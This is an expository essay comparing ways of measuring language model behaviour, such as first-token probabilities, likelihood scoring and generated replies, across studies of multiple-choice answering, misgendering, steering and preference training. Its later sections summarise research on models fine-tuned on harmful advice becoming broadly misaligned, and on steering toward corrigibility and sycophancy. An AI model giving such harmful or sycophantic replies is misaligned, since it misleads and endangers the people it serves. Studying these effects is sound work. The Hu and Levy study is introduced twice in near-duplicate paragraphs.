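Suppose the tutor begins with "The" 50% of the time, "What" 30% and "Think" 20%, and guides the student in 20% of the replies that begin with "The" and 95% of the others. The guidance rate is 0.10 + 0.285 + 0.19, or about 58%. The weights of the openings have no sampling error, so the researcher can draw most of the samples from replies that begin with "The", which need the most labels because that opening is the most common and its outcome is less certain. A real tutor has many more than three openings, and the researcher would have to put the rare ones in a single group.

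## Choosing an option versus writing an answer

Few tutoring replies contain a single token that determines which behaviour they show, but a researcher can get the model to produce such a token by asking it to choose between two descriptions of a reply, labelled A and B. A first-token measure compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the model's answer and takes the more probable letter as its choice.

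The measure assumes that the model would begin its reply with a letter. Suppose "A" (state the answer) has a probability of .06 as the first token, "B" (give a hint) has .09 and "Sure" has .70. The test then shows a preference for hints, which is 60% to 40% if the researcher rescales the two letters' probabilities to add up to one. But if the model then chooses A in 80% of the replies that begin with "Sure" and B in the rest, it will choose A in about 62% of all replies and B in 23%, not counting the 15% that begin another way.

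### Openings, refusals and option order

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared reading the first token, which was then the most common way to score multiple-choice tests, with reading what chat models wrote. They gave six Llama 2 and Mistral models 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to identify which option each written reply chose. It was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

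In the smallest Llama model, the most probable letter differed from the written answer 66.2% of the time. The mismatch rate fell to 13.3% in the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models.

Some mismatches arose because the model began with a conversational opening, as in the example with "Sure", and others because it refused to answer. The smallest Llama model declined to answer about half the survey questions and every question in the moral scenarios subject of a knowledge test. A first-token measure still assigns an answer to each of those questions. A considerable number of mismatches remained even when the model did answer.

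Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six but did not eliminate it. Showing them an example of the format could make it worse. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token measure gave C as the largest Llama model's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. In a tutoring test, an example meant only to show the format could therefore determine which behaviour the model seems to prefer.

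The order of the options also affected the first token more than the written answer in five of the six models. Some of the written answers' stability may come from refusals, since a model that refuses a question however the options are ordered is perfectly consistent.

Their follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The instructions were to answer with a single letter.

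| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Judged by its first token, Gemma seems to do little better than guessing, but its written answers are right about half the time. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter was the third token, and the Llama models began with a space. When the researchers read the later token instead, the results were slightly steadier but still less steady than the written answers, presumably because not every reply followed the usual pattern.

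Steadiness was measured as the entropy of a model's answers across small changes to the question, with zero meaning that the answer never changed. When the options were reordered, entropy was 1.04 for the small Llama model's first token and 0.68 for its written answer. For Mistral, both were 0.52. Typing errors and swapped words had smaller effects but showed the same pattern. In the two models with mismatches above 50%, written answers were also less biased toward particular letters than first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were statistically corrected for that bias.

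Mistral usually did start with a letter, and its accuracy was almost the same under both readings. The problem therefore seems to come mostly from reading a letter where the model would have written something else. All these models are old, so their mismatch rates are weak evidence about current ones. A researcher can still easily check for the problem by adding up the probabilities of the listed letters. If the total is small, the first token isn't measuring the choice.

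### Letters, full options and written answers

Lyu and colleagues tested on ten models whether scoring the whole option does better than scoring the first token. They listed the options in the prompt, then took the model's choice from the probability of each letter, from the probability of each option's full text, or from a written response. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each probability-based choice matched the written one. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, and Belebele tests reading comprehension.

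| Model | MMLU, letter | MMLU, full option | TruthfulQA, letter | TruthfulQA, full option | Belebele, letter | Belebele, full option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, chat | 39% | 56% | 48% | 33% | 83% | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 69% | 27% | 26% | 25% | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 81% | 54% | 83% | 26% | 82% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 85% | 72% | 78% | 60% | 93% | 80% |

Comparing the likelihoods of option letters usually matched the model's written answer better than comparing the likelihoods of full options. This is a bad sign for scoring reference responses by likelihood, because a tutoring reply is more like a full option than a letter. The likelihood of a full option also depends on its length and wording, which have nothing to do with the choice.

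Lyu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues on MMLU. For the small Llama chat model, Lyu and colleagues found that the letter and the written answer agreed 81% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues found 49% agreement (reported as a 51% mismatch). For Mistral, Lyu and colleagues found the lower agreement, 39% compared with at least 85%, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. One likely reason for the Llama result is that Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", after which a letter is a natural next token. It is less clear why agreement was so low for Mistral with that wording. An agreement rate applies to one model with one prompt, so a researcher who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

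Two measures can also give similar accuracy while producing different answers. On TruthfulQA, the model Vicuna was 20% accurate by the letter method and 22% accurate in its written answers, yet the two methods gave the same option only half the time. Similarly, a letter test and graded replies could both show that a tutor gives hints on 40% of questions but differ on which questions those are. A developer who wanted to find the questions on which the tutor gives away answers would need the two measures to match question by question.

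Lyu and colleagues also added worked examples to the prompt, a common way to get a model to follow a format. In all four models they tested this way, the examples made the choices based on probabilities agree less with the answers the models wrote without examples. Examples may make a test easier to score, but a student's question doesn't normally include them.

### Closer agreement when the format is fixed

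Later studies show that probabilities and written answers can agree closely if the model answers in the expected format. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate general statements about categories, such as "Ducks lay eggs", mostly on a scale from −3 to +3, and to respond with the number alone.

For six models with seven to nine billion parameters, the researchers compared the number the model wrote under greedy decoding with its expected rating. The expected rating is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If +2 has a probability of .6, +1 has .3 and −1 has .1, the expected rating is 1.4, but the model will normally write +2. Across 582 statements, the correlation between the two ratings ranged from .77 to .99, depending on the model and the question. Nearly all the probability was on valid answers, so the models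 hardly ever began with words like "Sure".

Even under greedy decoding, the written answer was not always the most probable one. The two matched on between 58% and 99% of the statements. The lowest figure came from a question with answers from 0 to 100. A model may write such a number in more than one token, and greedy decoding can then miss the most probable number. For some models, the tokenizer also split the prompts for the two measurements slightly differently. Abassy and colleagues therefore regard the mismatch as an upper limit on the real difference.

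*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) found similarly close results on a test in which models pick the moral of a fable from five options. On 100 fables at temperature 1, Llama 3.3's accuracy was 70.0% when scored by the token it generated and 71.0% when scored by the most probable option letter. GPT-4o's was 83.0% and 81.5%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

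This evidence is much weaker than it may seem, because both readings come from the same token, one by sampling it and the other by taking the most probable letter. At temperature 0 they would be identical whenever the model began with an option letter. The study also compared only accuracy, which can be similar even when the choices differ, as happened with Vicuna. It shows that current ways of prompting can make a model put its answer in the first token, but not that the model would express the same view in a paragraph of its own.

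*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* found that log-likelihoods gave steadier accuracy than generated answers when the persona in a Llama model's prompt changed. Wang and colleagues had found written answers steadier when they changed the questions. The two findings are compatible. The Llama model was told to reply with only a letter, and sampling at a temperature of 0.1 still added a little noise, which scoring avoids. In the older models that Wang and colleagues tested, the first token was often not the answer, so any change in the prompt could shift the letters' small probabilities. Steadiness is therefore a reason to prefer scoring only once the researcher has checked that the answer appears at the scored token.

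### What the list of options changes

Even if a model always wrote the letter that the probabilities predict, the list of options could still affect its choice. Marcuzzo and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84% to 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85% to 17%. Both models usually picked one of the wrong morals instead.

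In a separate test, the models had labelled each moral true or false for its fable. GPT-4o had labelled as false about 21% of the morals it later chose over "None of the other options", compared with 38% for Claude and 49% for DeepSeek V3. A model may thus choose an option just because it is on the list. A tutoring model that has to choose between stating the answer and giving a hint might pick the hint, even if with a real student it would instead ask to see the student's working. Adding "neither" as a third option may not be enough to reveal this.

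Marcuzzo and colleagues also had three models write their own morals, which human annotators rated from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the fable. GPT-4o averaged 3.83, Claude 3.76 and Llama 3.3 3.66, where 3 means that the moral captures part of the message and 4 that it fits well. GPT-4o had a clear lead over Llama of about ten percentage points when choosing from five options, but its lead in writing was only 0.17 of a point, which is small compared with the variation between ratings (a standard deviation of about 1.3). Accuracy and ratings are on different scales, so these results can't show whether the models are better at choosing morals than at writing them.

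*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* gives a more direct example of a tendency that choice questions miss. The researchers first gave four models different personas, such as a woman or a migrant, and compared their accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Only five of the 720 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the models seemed almost unbiased.

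The researchers then had the user give the same kind of personal information and ask what salary to request in a job interview in Denver. They generated 30 answers for each combination of persona, field and seniority. This time 111 of 400 comparisons (28%) were significant, and the models often suggested lower salaries for women than for men. In a third test, the models graded a user's answer to a multiple-choice question. Where the results differed significantly by sex, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong.

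This contrast probably arises because a knowledge question has one right answer, while salary advice has many defensible ones. A model that can identify the right answer has little reason to choose another, but its tendencies can affect which salary advice it gives. Answer length can't explain the contrast, because the salary prompt also required a bare number. Similarly, in tutoring, if a multiple-choice question asks which response good teachers recommend, a model that can identify that response will choose the hint, whatever it does when a student asks for help.

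### Asking about text and measuring its probability

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, make the strongest case for direct probabilities. They compared two ways of testing what models know about English. In the direct method, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the other, they showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

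"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing a model: reading the probabilities it assigns to words or sentences, and asking it questions about them. The study used three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words, judging one sentence, and comparing two sentences. In one item, the model had to favour "arrow" over "interview" as the next word after "The archer released the". Reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking questions, or better. The results of the two methods also correlated less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from simple word prediction.

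Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about language is not good evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, rejects the comparison. He argues that a model's mistakes reflect its competence because, unlike a person who can correct a slip with more time, it computes the same distribution for the same context however long it has. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences may contain the information even when the model cannot use it to answer a question about those sentences.

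Both of the study's methods use probabilities, so it doesn't compare scoring with free writing. In tutoring, asking a model whether it would give a hint is a question about its own response, much like asking it which sentence is better. Scoring the probability of the hint itself, given the student's message, is more direct. If the study's finding carries over to tendencies, it favours scoring whole replies over the letter test.

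The argument that written answers can understate a model's knowledge doesn't count against observing what a tutor writes, because it doesn't extend to tendencies. "Has" is correct after "Every child" regardless of the model, so if the probabilities are right and the written answer is wrong, the answer has understated the model's knowledge. A tendency has no such independent standard. Suppose a tutor assigns a hint a high probability but usually gives the answer outright when a student asks. The researcher wants to measure what the student receives, so the outright answer isn't a poor report of an underlying preference for hints.

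Direct measurement isn't always better for knowledge either. Abassy and colleagues computed how probable a model found the words "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes", and did the same for other general statements. These probabilities correlated with people's ratings of how acceptable the statements were at .39 to .46, while the ratings the models gave when asked correlated at .51 to .84. Abassy and colleagues suggest that because the statements differ in every word, their probabilities also reflect how common and how long the words are. Hu and Levy's paired sentences often differ in a single word, which removes most of that effect. A hint and a direct answer differ in nearly every word, so in this respect they are more like Abassy and colleagues' statements.

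### An answer before or after a rationale

None of these comparisons separates the effect of writing an answer from the effect of reasoning through the question in writing. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) tests the effect of reasoning while keeping the model and the facts in the prompt the same. The models in the study simulate customers by using a shopper's purchase history to predict whether the shopper will act on an offer, for example by redeeming a coupon.

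For the scored reading, the researchers asked the model to answer exactly yes or no, then divided the probability of "yes" at the first token by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For the generated reading, the model first wrote two to four sentences of first-person reasoning. The researchers then stopped it, added the same request for yes or no, and calculated the probability in the same way. Both readings are therefore token probabilities, and "generated" refers only to the reasoning written before the answer.

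They compared each set of predictions with what the customers had done, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen customer who acted gets a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and one point means a difference of 0.01 in AUC.

| Task | Training | AUC, scored | AUC, after rationale | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | None for the task | .591 | .613 | −2.2 |
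| | Many retail questions, answer first | .697 | .682 | +1.5 |
| | Customer personas | .626 | .531 | +9.5 |
| | Retail questions, partly with rationales | .721 | .584 | +13.7 |
| Online vouchers, Southeast Asia | None for the task | .637 | .612 | +2.5 |
| | Many retail questions, answer first | .664 | .580 | +8.4 |
| | Customer personas | .664 | .519 | +14.5 |
| | Retail questions, partly with rationales | .683 | .558 | +12.5 |
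| Grocery campaigns, US | None for the task | .786 | .747 | +3.9 |
| | The same task, answer first | .808 | .778 | +3.0 |
| | Retail questions, partly with rationales | .790 | .698 | +9.3 |

Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that the scored reading was better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points. Their main table contains only 12 comparisons, of which 11 favour the scored reading. The missing comparison probably comes from their fourth task, on how customers respond when a shop stops selling a product, which the table leaves out. The table's twelfth row, not shown here, is for GPT-5.5, whose interface gives no token probabilities. For that model, they compared a likelihood stated before an explanation with one stated after it. Stating the likelihood first was better by 1.4 points, just below their reported range.

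Without GPT-5.5, the table has 11 comparisons of token probabilities, and 10 of them favour scoring. A sign test gives this a p-value of about .01, compared with the reported .003 for 12 of 13. Both p-values overstate the evidence somewhat, because the test assumes independent comparisons and these share models and customers. The direction is still fairly convincing. In the US task, the 95% confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero.

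The effect seems to depend more on the kind of training a model has had than on the amount. Kraisingkorn and colleagues suggest that the amount of task-specific training matters, contrasting the large differences after training with the reversed one in the untuned model. This is less certain, because the reversal occurred on only one of the three tasks, and on the other two the untuned model also did better when scored. The model trained on the US task itself had a slightly smaller difference than the untuned model, while the model trained on customer personas had the largest difference of all.

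The most surprising results came from the model trained to write rationales. Its training matched the generated format best, yet it did worse than the untuned model on all three tasks after writing a rationale and better on all three when scored directly. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the training helped, and the same could happen when comparing a tutor before and after training.

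### Why the rationale made the predictions worse

Kraisingkorn and colleagues examined about 9,000 rationales to find out what went wrong. Where the loss was larger, the rationales tended to omit the feature that best predicted the outcome, and the rank correlation with that feature fell from 0.72 to 0.31. The rationales also became more alike, and in the worst case a third of them used one of three openings. The most visible problem, probabilities very close to 0 or 1, did not correlate with the size of the loss. These findings are correlational, so they don't establish that the poor rationales caused the poor predictions.

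The researchers' general explanation is that the rationale acts as a bottleneck, so evidence it omits or distorts cannot reach the answer. This seems too strong, because the customer's purchase history is still in the prompt when the model answers and the network can use it directly. The rationale more likely competes with that evidence, because a model that has just written that a customer loves a bargain will assign "yes" a higher probability.

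Chance may also explain part of the difference, because a rationale drawn at random can point toward yes for one customer and no for another with a similar history. This adds noise to the ranking even if the model would rank the two correctly on average. Averaging the probability over several rationales for each customer would show how much of the difference comes from this noise.

A model can rank customers perfectly and still assign them probabilities that are all far too high. Kraisingkorn and colleagues measured the accuracy of the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. After a rationale, several of their models had better-calibrated probabilities than before but ranked customers worse.

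In a third reading, the model stated a likelihood from 0 to 100 before giving any verdict. This improved the Brier score from 0.47 to 0.15 and ranked customers about as well as the scored reading. The original score was very poor, since predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25. The improved score is unremarkable, since predicting 20% for everyone in the coupon task, where about 20% of customers acted, would score 0.16. The stated number was accurate only for outcome rates that had occurred in training, and it did worse than the scored reading in models whose token probabilities were already well calibrated.

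The study covers yes-or-no retail decisions. Every model except GPT-5.5 is derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of the language models is the best tool for making the predictions. In the task on discontinued products, a conventional statistical model had an AUC of .838, compared with .766 for the best language model.

A more basic limit is that the researchers were trying to predict the customers' recorded behaviour, so they judged each reading by how closely it matched that behaviour. In a study of a model's own tendency, the standard is what the model does in use. If a tutor writes a rationale before it replies to students, its tendency is what it does after the rationale. A score taken without the rationale might predict more accurately which students need a hint, but it would be a worse measure of how often the tutor gives one.

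### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write such a rationale by default, often a much longer one. The rate at which such a model makes a given choice is the average probability of that choice across all the reasoning it might write, weighted by how likely each passage of reasoning is. A tutor's guidance rate is likewise a weighted average over its possible openings.

Suppose that in 60% of its reasoning passages a tutoring model writes that the student hasn't tried the problem yet, and then gives a hint 90% of the time. In the other 40% it writes that the question is simple, and then gives a hint 20% of the time. The overall rate of hints is 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. A researcher who reads the probability of a hint after a single passage will get either 90% or 20%. Reading it with no reasoning could give a figure higher or lower than any of these.

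A researcher can estimate the rate by sampling many passages, reading the probability of the choice after each, and averaging. Thelwall and Yang used much the same procedure when they averaged ChatGPT's rating probabilities over five runs. Averaging probabilities is more precise than counting one answer per passage because it removes the randomness of sampling the final token. The gain is small if each passage nearly determines the answer. In the tutoring example, most of the variation comes from which passage the tutor writes, and only sampling more passages can reduce it.

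There is some evidence that reasoning changes how models respond to a list of options. In the study of fables, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 chose the right moral 77% of the time, compared with 71% for DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without reasoning. R1 did worse than V3 at judging whether a single moral was true or false, scoring 76% against 81%, but it was more consistent. R1 had earlier rejected about 18% of the morals it wrongly chose over "None of the other options", whereas V3 had rejected about half of its own wrong choices. Marcuzzo and colleagues ran the reasoning models only once, and the two models may differ in more than their reasoning, so the mixed pattern matters more than the exact figures. Researchers can't assume that a result from the model without reasoning also holds for the one with it.

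Abassy and colleagues found close agreement between probabilities and written ratings, but they compared the two only in models that answered at once, so the finding may not hold for reasoning models. They switched reasoning off in the one small model that offered it, to keep the task closer to the one people had done. GPT-5.5's results are also hard to interpret here. Whether it gave its number or its explanation first made a small difference, but as a reasoning model it may already have worked through the question before writing either.

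## Whole responses: does a likelihood shift appear in what the model writes?

A choice question limits the behaviour to one token, but whether a tutor guides a student depends on the whole reply. Misgendering falls between these cases because it takes only one wrong pronoun, but a model can write that pronoun anywhere in a text or avoid pronouns altogether. *Agree to Disagree?* compared likelihood and generation tests of misgendering in six open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families, using the pronouns he, she, they and the newer xe. The two kinds of test gave conflicting results on 20.2% of all items and 24.2% of those with xe.

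### Two versions of each misgendering test

The researchers started from three datasets, each designed for only one kind of test. Two of them, MISGENDERED and RUFF, contain sentences with a blank. One MISGENDERED item states that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs and that Aamari was very stoic, then leaves a blank before "rarely showed any emotion". RUFF's sentences refer to people by occupation and show their pronoun in use. In the likelihood test, a program fills the blank with each pronoun in turn and takes the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

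The third dataset, TANGO, contains openings of texts for the model to continue. In one, Jaime is an American actor and "they are known for their roles in film".

The researchers turned the sentences with blanks into a generation test by cutting each text just before the blank and having the model write five 50-token continuations. In a second version, they filled the blank correctly and let the model continue from the end of the sentence. A program recorded the first pronoun in each continuation and counted continuations with no pronoun as correct.

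For TANGO they worked in the other direction, starting from the models' own continuations. They shortened each one so that it contained a single pronoun, then had a mostly rule-based program rewrite it with each of the other pronouns. One model had continued the text about Jaime with "In 2017, she played the role of the main character", so the program made versions with he, they and xe. They then compared the likelihoods of the four versions. The program sometimes gets a second verb wrong, which would make a version less probable for reasons unrelated to gender.

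### Agreement on the models' own sentences

The conflict rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a model got the pronoun right on 90% of items in each test and the two results were unrelated, the tests would still agree on 82% of items. The researchers therefore also calculated a correlation for each model and pronoun. It is 1 if the results always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

On MISGENDERED, with the text cut before the blank, 22 of the 23 correlations were between −0.05 and 0.08, and the other was 0.18. A 24th was undefined because the larger Mixtral model chose xe correctly every time in the likelihood test. A model's choice in the blank therefore barely predicted which pronoun it would write in its continuation. Results for RUFF were similar. On TANGO, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

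The researchers conclude that the models would be unlikely to write the sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF. The likelihood test also scores the words after the blank, so "rarely showed any emotion" can affect which pronoun scores highest. A model that continues freely after "Aamari was very stoic" may write something quite different.

Some of the agreement on TANGO comes from the test's design, however, because the researchers compared each generated text with a likelihood score for a version of the same text. If a model writes "she" and continues in a way that suits it, the later words raise the likelihood of the "she" version. The researchers acknowledge that the two results aren't independent. Scoring one set of continuations and counting pronouns in another would show how much of the correlation remains.

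### What human readers found

Two of the researchers read 2,400 of the texts generated from MISGENDERED and RUFF. They marked whether each text used the correct pronoun, misgendered the person or contained no pronoun. On 200 texts that both read, they agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time. For many models, the program agreed with the human labels less often than that.

The program missed misgendering that came after a correct first pronoun, and it counted pronouns as wrong when they referred to someone else in the text. Both mistakes lower the measured agreement between the likelihood and generation tests, so part of the 20.2% is grading error.

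The human readers also found behaviour that neither automatic test could detect. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation. The largest Llama model did this particularly with xe, although it generally used the other pronouns correctly. The likelihood test cannot detect this avoidance, because every version it scores contains a pronoun. Similarly, a test that scores one hint and one direct answer cannot detect any other kind of reply. Some models also added gendered words. When the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his, some still called Elizabeth a girl.

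The researchers recommend matching the test to the system's use, by measuring likelihoods if it ranks existing sentences and testing generated text if it writes. This is sensible, but a developer may still want to know whether a change in likelihood at least signals a change in what the model writes.

### Three models trained on harmful advice

Fine-tuning on harmful advice in one field can make a model give harmful replies in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Likelihood measures should detect this effect easily, because the change in behaviour is large. Haseeb and Tahir measured both the margins and the generated replies of their three fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model with three billion parameters. On the 50 response pairs they used for development, the margin moved toward the harmful reply in 149 of 150 comparisons.

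For the generation test, each version wrote eight replies to each of 168 prompts outside its training field. A judge model scored the replies, and the researchers counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. On nine further prompts, they measured both the margin and the rate of misaligned replies, with 16 replies per prompt.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
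|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin shift, 50 pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Mean margin shift, 10 further pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned replies, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Mean margin, nine prompts | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned replies, same nine prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Mean margin, three attention heads replaced | −0.066 | −0.107 | −0.122 |
| Misaligned replies, five attention heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

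The shifts correctly show that all three versions became more inclined to give harmful replies, but they are much less useful for comparing the versions. The shifts on the ten further pairs are almost identical, while the rates of harmful replies on the 168 prompts differ by nearly eight percentage points. The medical version has a larger shift than the sports version on the 50 pairs, perhaps because it wrote the reference responses, but its rate of harmful replies is slightly lower.

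The absolute margins on the nine prompts are close to zero, and about half of the replies are misaligned. The margin compares only two texts, while the rate of misaligned replies depends on where the researchers set the judge's thresholds. A stricter threshold would lower the rate without changing the margin, so a margin of zero does not imply a 50% chance of a harmful reply.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For the medical version, the margin was 0.62 on one prompt and −0.33 on another, and it favoured the harmless reply on five of the nine prompts. The paper doesn't give a misalignment rate for each prompt, so we can't check whether the prompts with the highest margins also produced the most harmful replies, which would have been more informative than the averages.

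### When the researchers reversed part of the training

The last two rows of the table are better evidence that margins and behaviour change together. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between positions in a text) that contributed most to the harmful behaviour. They chose five in each version and replaced those heads' outputs with the original Qwen model's. The rate of misaligned replies fell by 16 percentage points in the medical version, 38 in finance and 31 in sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers changed the average rates by about five points or less.

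In a separate test, replacing only the three heads that all the versions had in common lowered the margins by about 0.06 for medical, 0.12 for finance and 0.10 for sports, the same order as the falls in the rates. Across all six combinations of version and condition, higher margins go with higher rates, except that before the replacement the sports version has a slightly lower margin but a slightly higher rate than the medical version.

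This pattern is more orderly than the misgendering results would suggest, but the researchers measured the margins after replacing three heads and the rates after replacing five. They also found the heads by looking for activations that separated harmful from harmless reference responses, so they selected the intervention partly for its effect on texts like those they scored.

The size of a margin change is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Suppose both finance replies are 100 tokens long. A fall of 0.12 per token in the margin then makes the harmful reply about 160,000 times less likely relative to the harmless one, but misaligned replies became only about four times rarer.

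Three models and nine prompts can therefore support a claim about direction, but not a formula for converting one measure into the other. In this setting, training that raised the margin produced models that often wrote harmful replies, and reversing part of that training lowered both the margin and the rate of harmful replies. However, all three models come from the same base model and nearly the same training procedure. If the rates varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over nine prompts would also have a margin of error of about 20 points, more than the difference between any two versions before the replacement.

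### Steering that works on options

Steering changes a model's behaviour without training it. The researcher runs the model on pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and records the model's internal activations. In contrastive activation addition, the average difference between them becomes the steering vector,

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*⁺ᵢ − *h*⁻ᵢ),

where *h*⁺ᵢ and *h*⁻ᵢ are the activations for the two texts in pair *i*. While the model is running, a program adds α*v* to its activations. A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it.

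Researchers have often tested steering with multiple-choice questions. Pres and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. They steered a Llama 2 model toward corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change it, while a system prompt told it never to allow this. A user then asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given two options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

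The example has only one sampled reply in each format, so it can't show how often steering fails in open replies. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the same method on a larger scale, with four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. Raj used one set of two-option questions to choose the steering layer and strength, limited the loss of accuracy on three general tests, and then checked the chosen settings on new questions.

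Steering reliably changed the probability of the intended option. Across 109 steering settings, the average change was 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

Raj then tested three of the behaviours in open replies. Each model answered 24 prompts per behaviour without steering and with steering in each direction. The steering settings allowed a loss of up to three percentage points on the general tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, with the source model and steering condition hidden.

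| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as the option test predicted. Steering away from refusal reduced refusals, but steering toward refusal didn't increase them. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score.

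A change of subject probably doesn't explain the failure with hallucination, because the same vectors worked on unfamiliar questions as long as the model could choose an option. When Raj applied them to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, seven of the eight combinations of model and direction shifted the intended way.

General damage to the models may be part of the explanation. Under the same settings, their perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average and their accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems fell by about ten percentage points. A model that has become worse at predicting text might invent more facts whichever way the researcher pushes it. A two-option test would miss much of this, because it rescales the two options' probabilities so that they add up to one.

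Some steered replies did not end within 4,096 tokens. This happened with Llama 3.1 on seven of the 24 prompts when it was steered away from refusal, and on five when it was steered toward hallucination. Raj removed all three replies to each of these prompts for that model, 12 sets out of 288, so the averages leave out the cases where steering did the most obvious harm.

Another weakness of the open-reply test is that each model wrote only one reply per prompt and condition, using greedy decoding, which can hide changes in less likely replies. Raj also did not check the judge's scores against human ratings. These problems make the small difference for refusal uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain the clear contrast between sycophancy and hallucination.

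### Scoring open-ended continuations

Pres and colleagues want tests of steering to resemble the setting where people will use it, but they also object to looking only at generated text. Their earlier example of a choice between two cars shows why, since the model wrote the patient answer even though impatient words together had more than half the probability. They therefore propose scoring the likelihoods of open-ended continuations, with no options in the prompt.

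For each of 50 prompts, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite. The researchers computed the log-likelihood of each continuation with and without steering and put the values on a common scale. They averaged the changes separately for matching and opposite continuations, using the texts on which the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest, so that texts the model already strongly favoured or rejected would not dominate the result.

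The table shows results for the weakest quarter. Inference-time intervention, a second steering method, adjusts selected attention heads to make a model more truthful.

| Steering | Matching continuations | Opposite continuations | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward truthfulness, inference-time intervention | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Away from hallucination, activation addition | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
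| Toward corrigibility, activation addition | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Toward short-term rewards, activation addition | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

Steering toward short-term rewards made short-term continuations less likely. The gap grew only because the far-sighted continuations fell further. The last column, calculated here from the other two, would therefore suggest on its own that steering worked in all four cases. The main advantage of reporting the two changes separately is that readers can see what happened to each, and it would be easy to do the same with a hint and a direct answer.

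Pres and colleagues conclude that some steering methods work less well than earlier studies reported. Their evidence is mostly the likelihoods that models assigned to text written by GPT-4. They didn't count how often the steered model showed each behaviour in its own replies, so a low score might mean that steering had failed, or that it had changed the model's behaviour but the model used different words from GPT-4's. They consider this difference in wording less serious when comparing the same texts before and after steering. They also acknowledge that scoring fixed continuations can miss cases where only the most likely token shows the behaviour.

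### Why preference optimisation needs particular care

Preference optimisation can widen the gap in the same misleading way, and it does so by training on the gap itself. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a guiding reply *g* that people preferred to a direct answer *d* is

loss = −log σ(β{[ℓ(*g*) − ℓ(*d*)] in the trained model − [ℓ(*g*) − ℓ(*d*)] in the starting model}).

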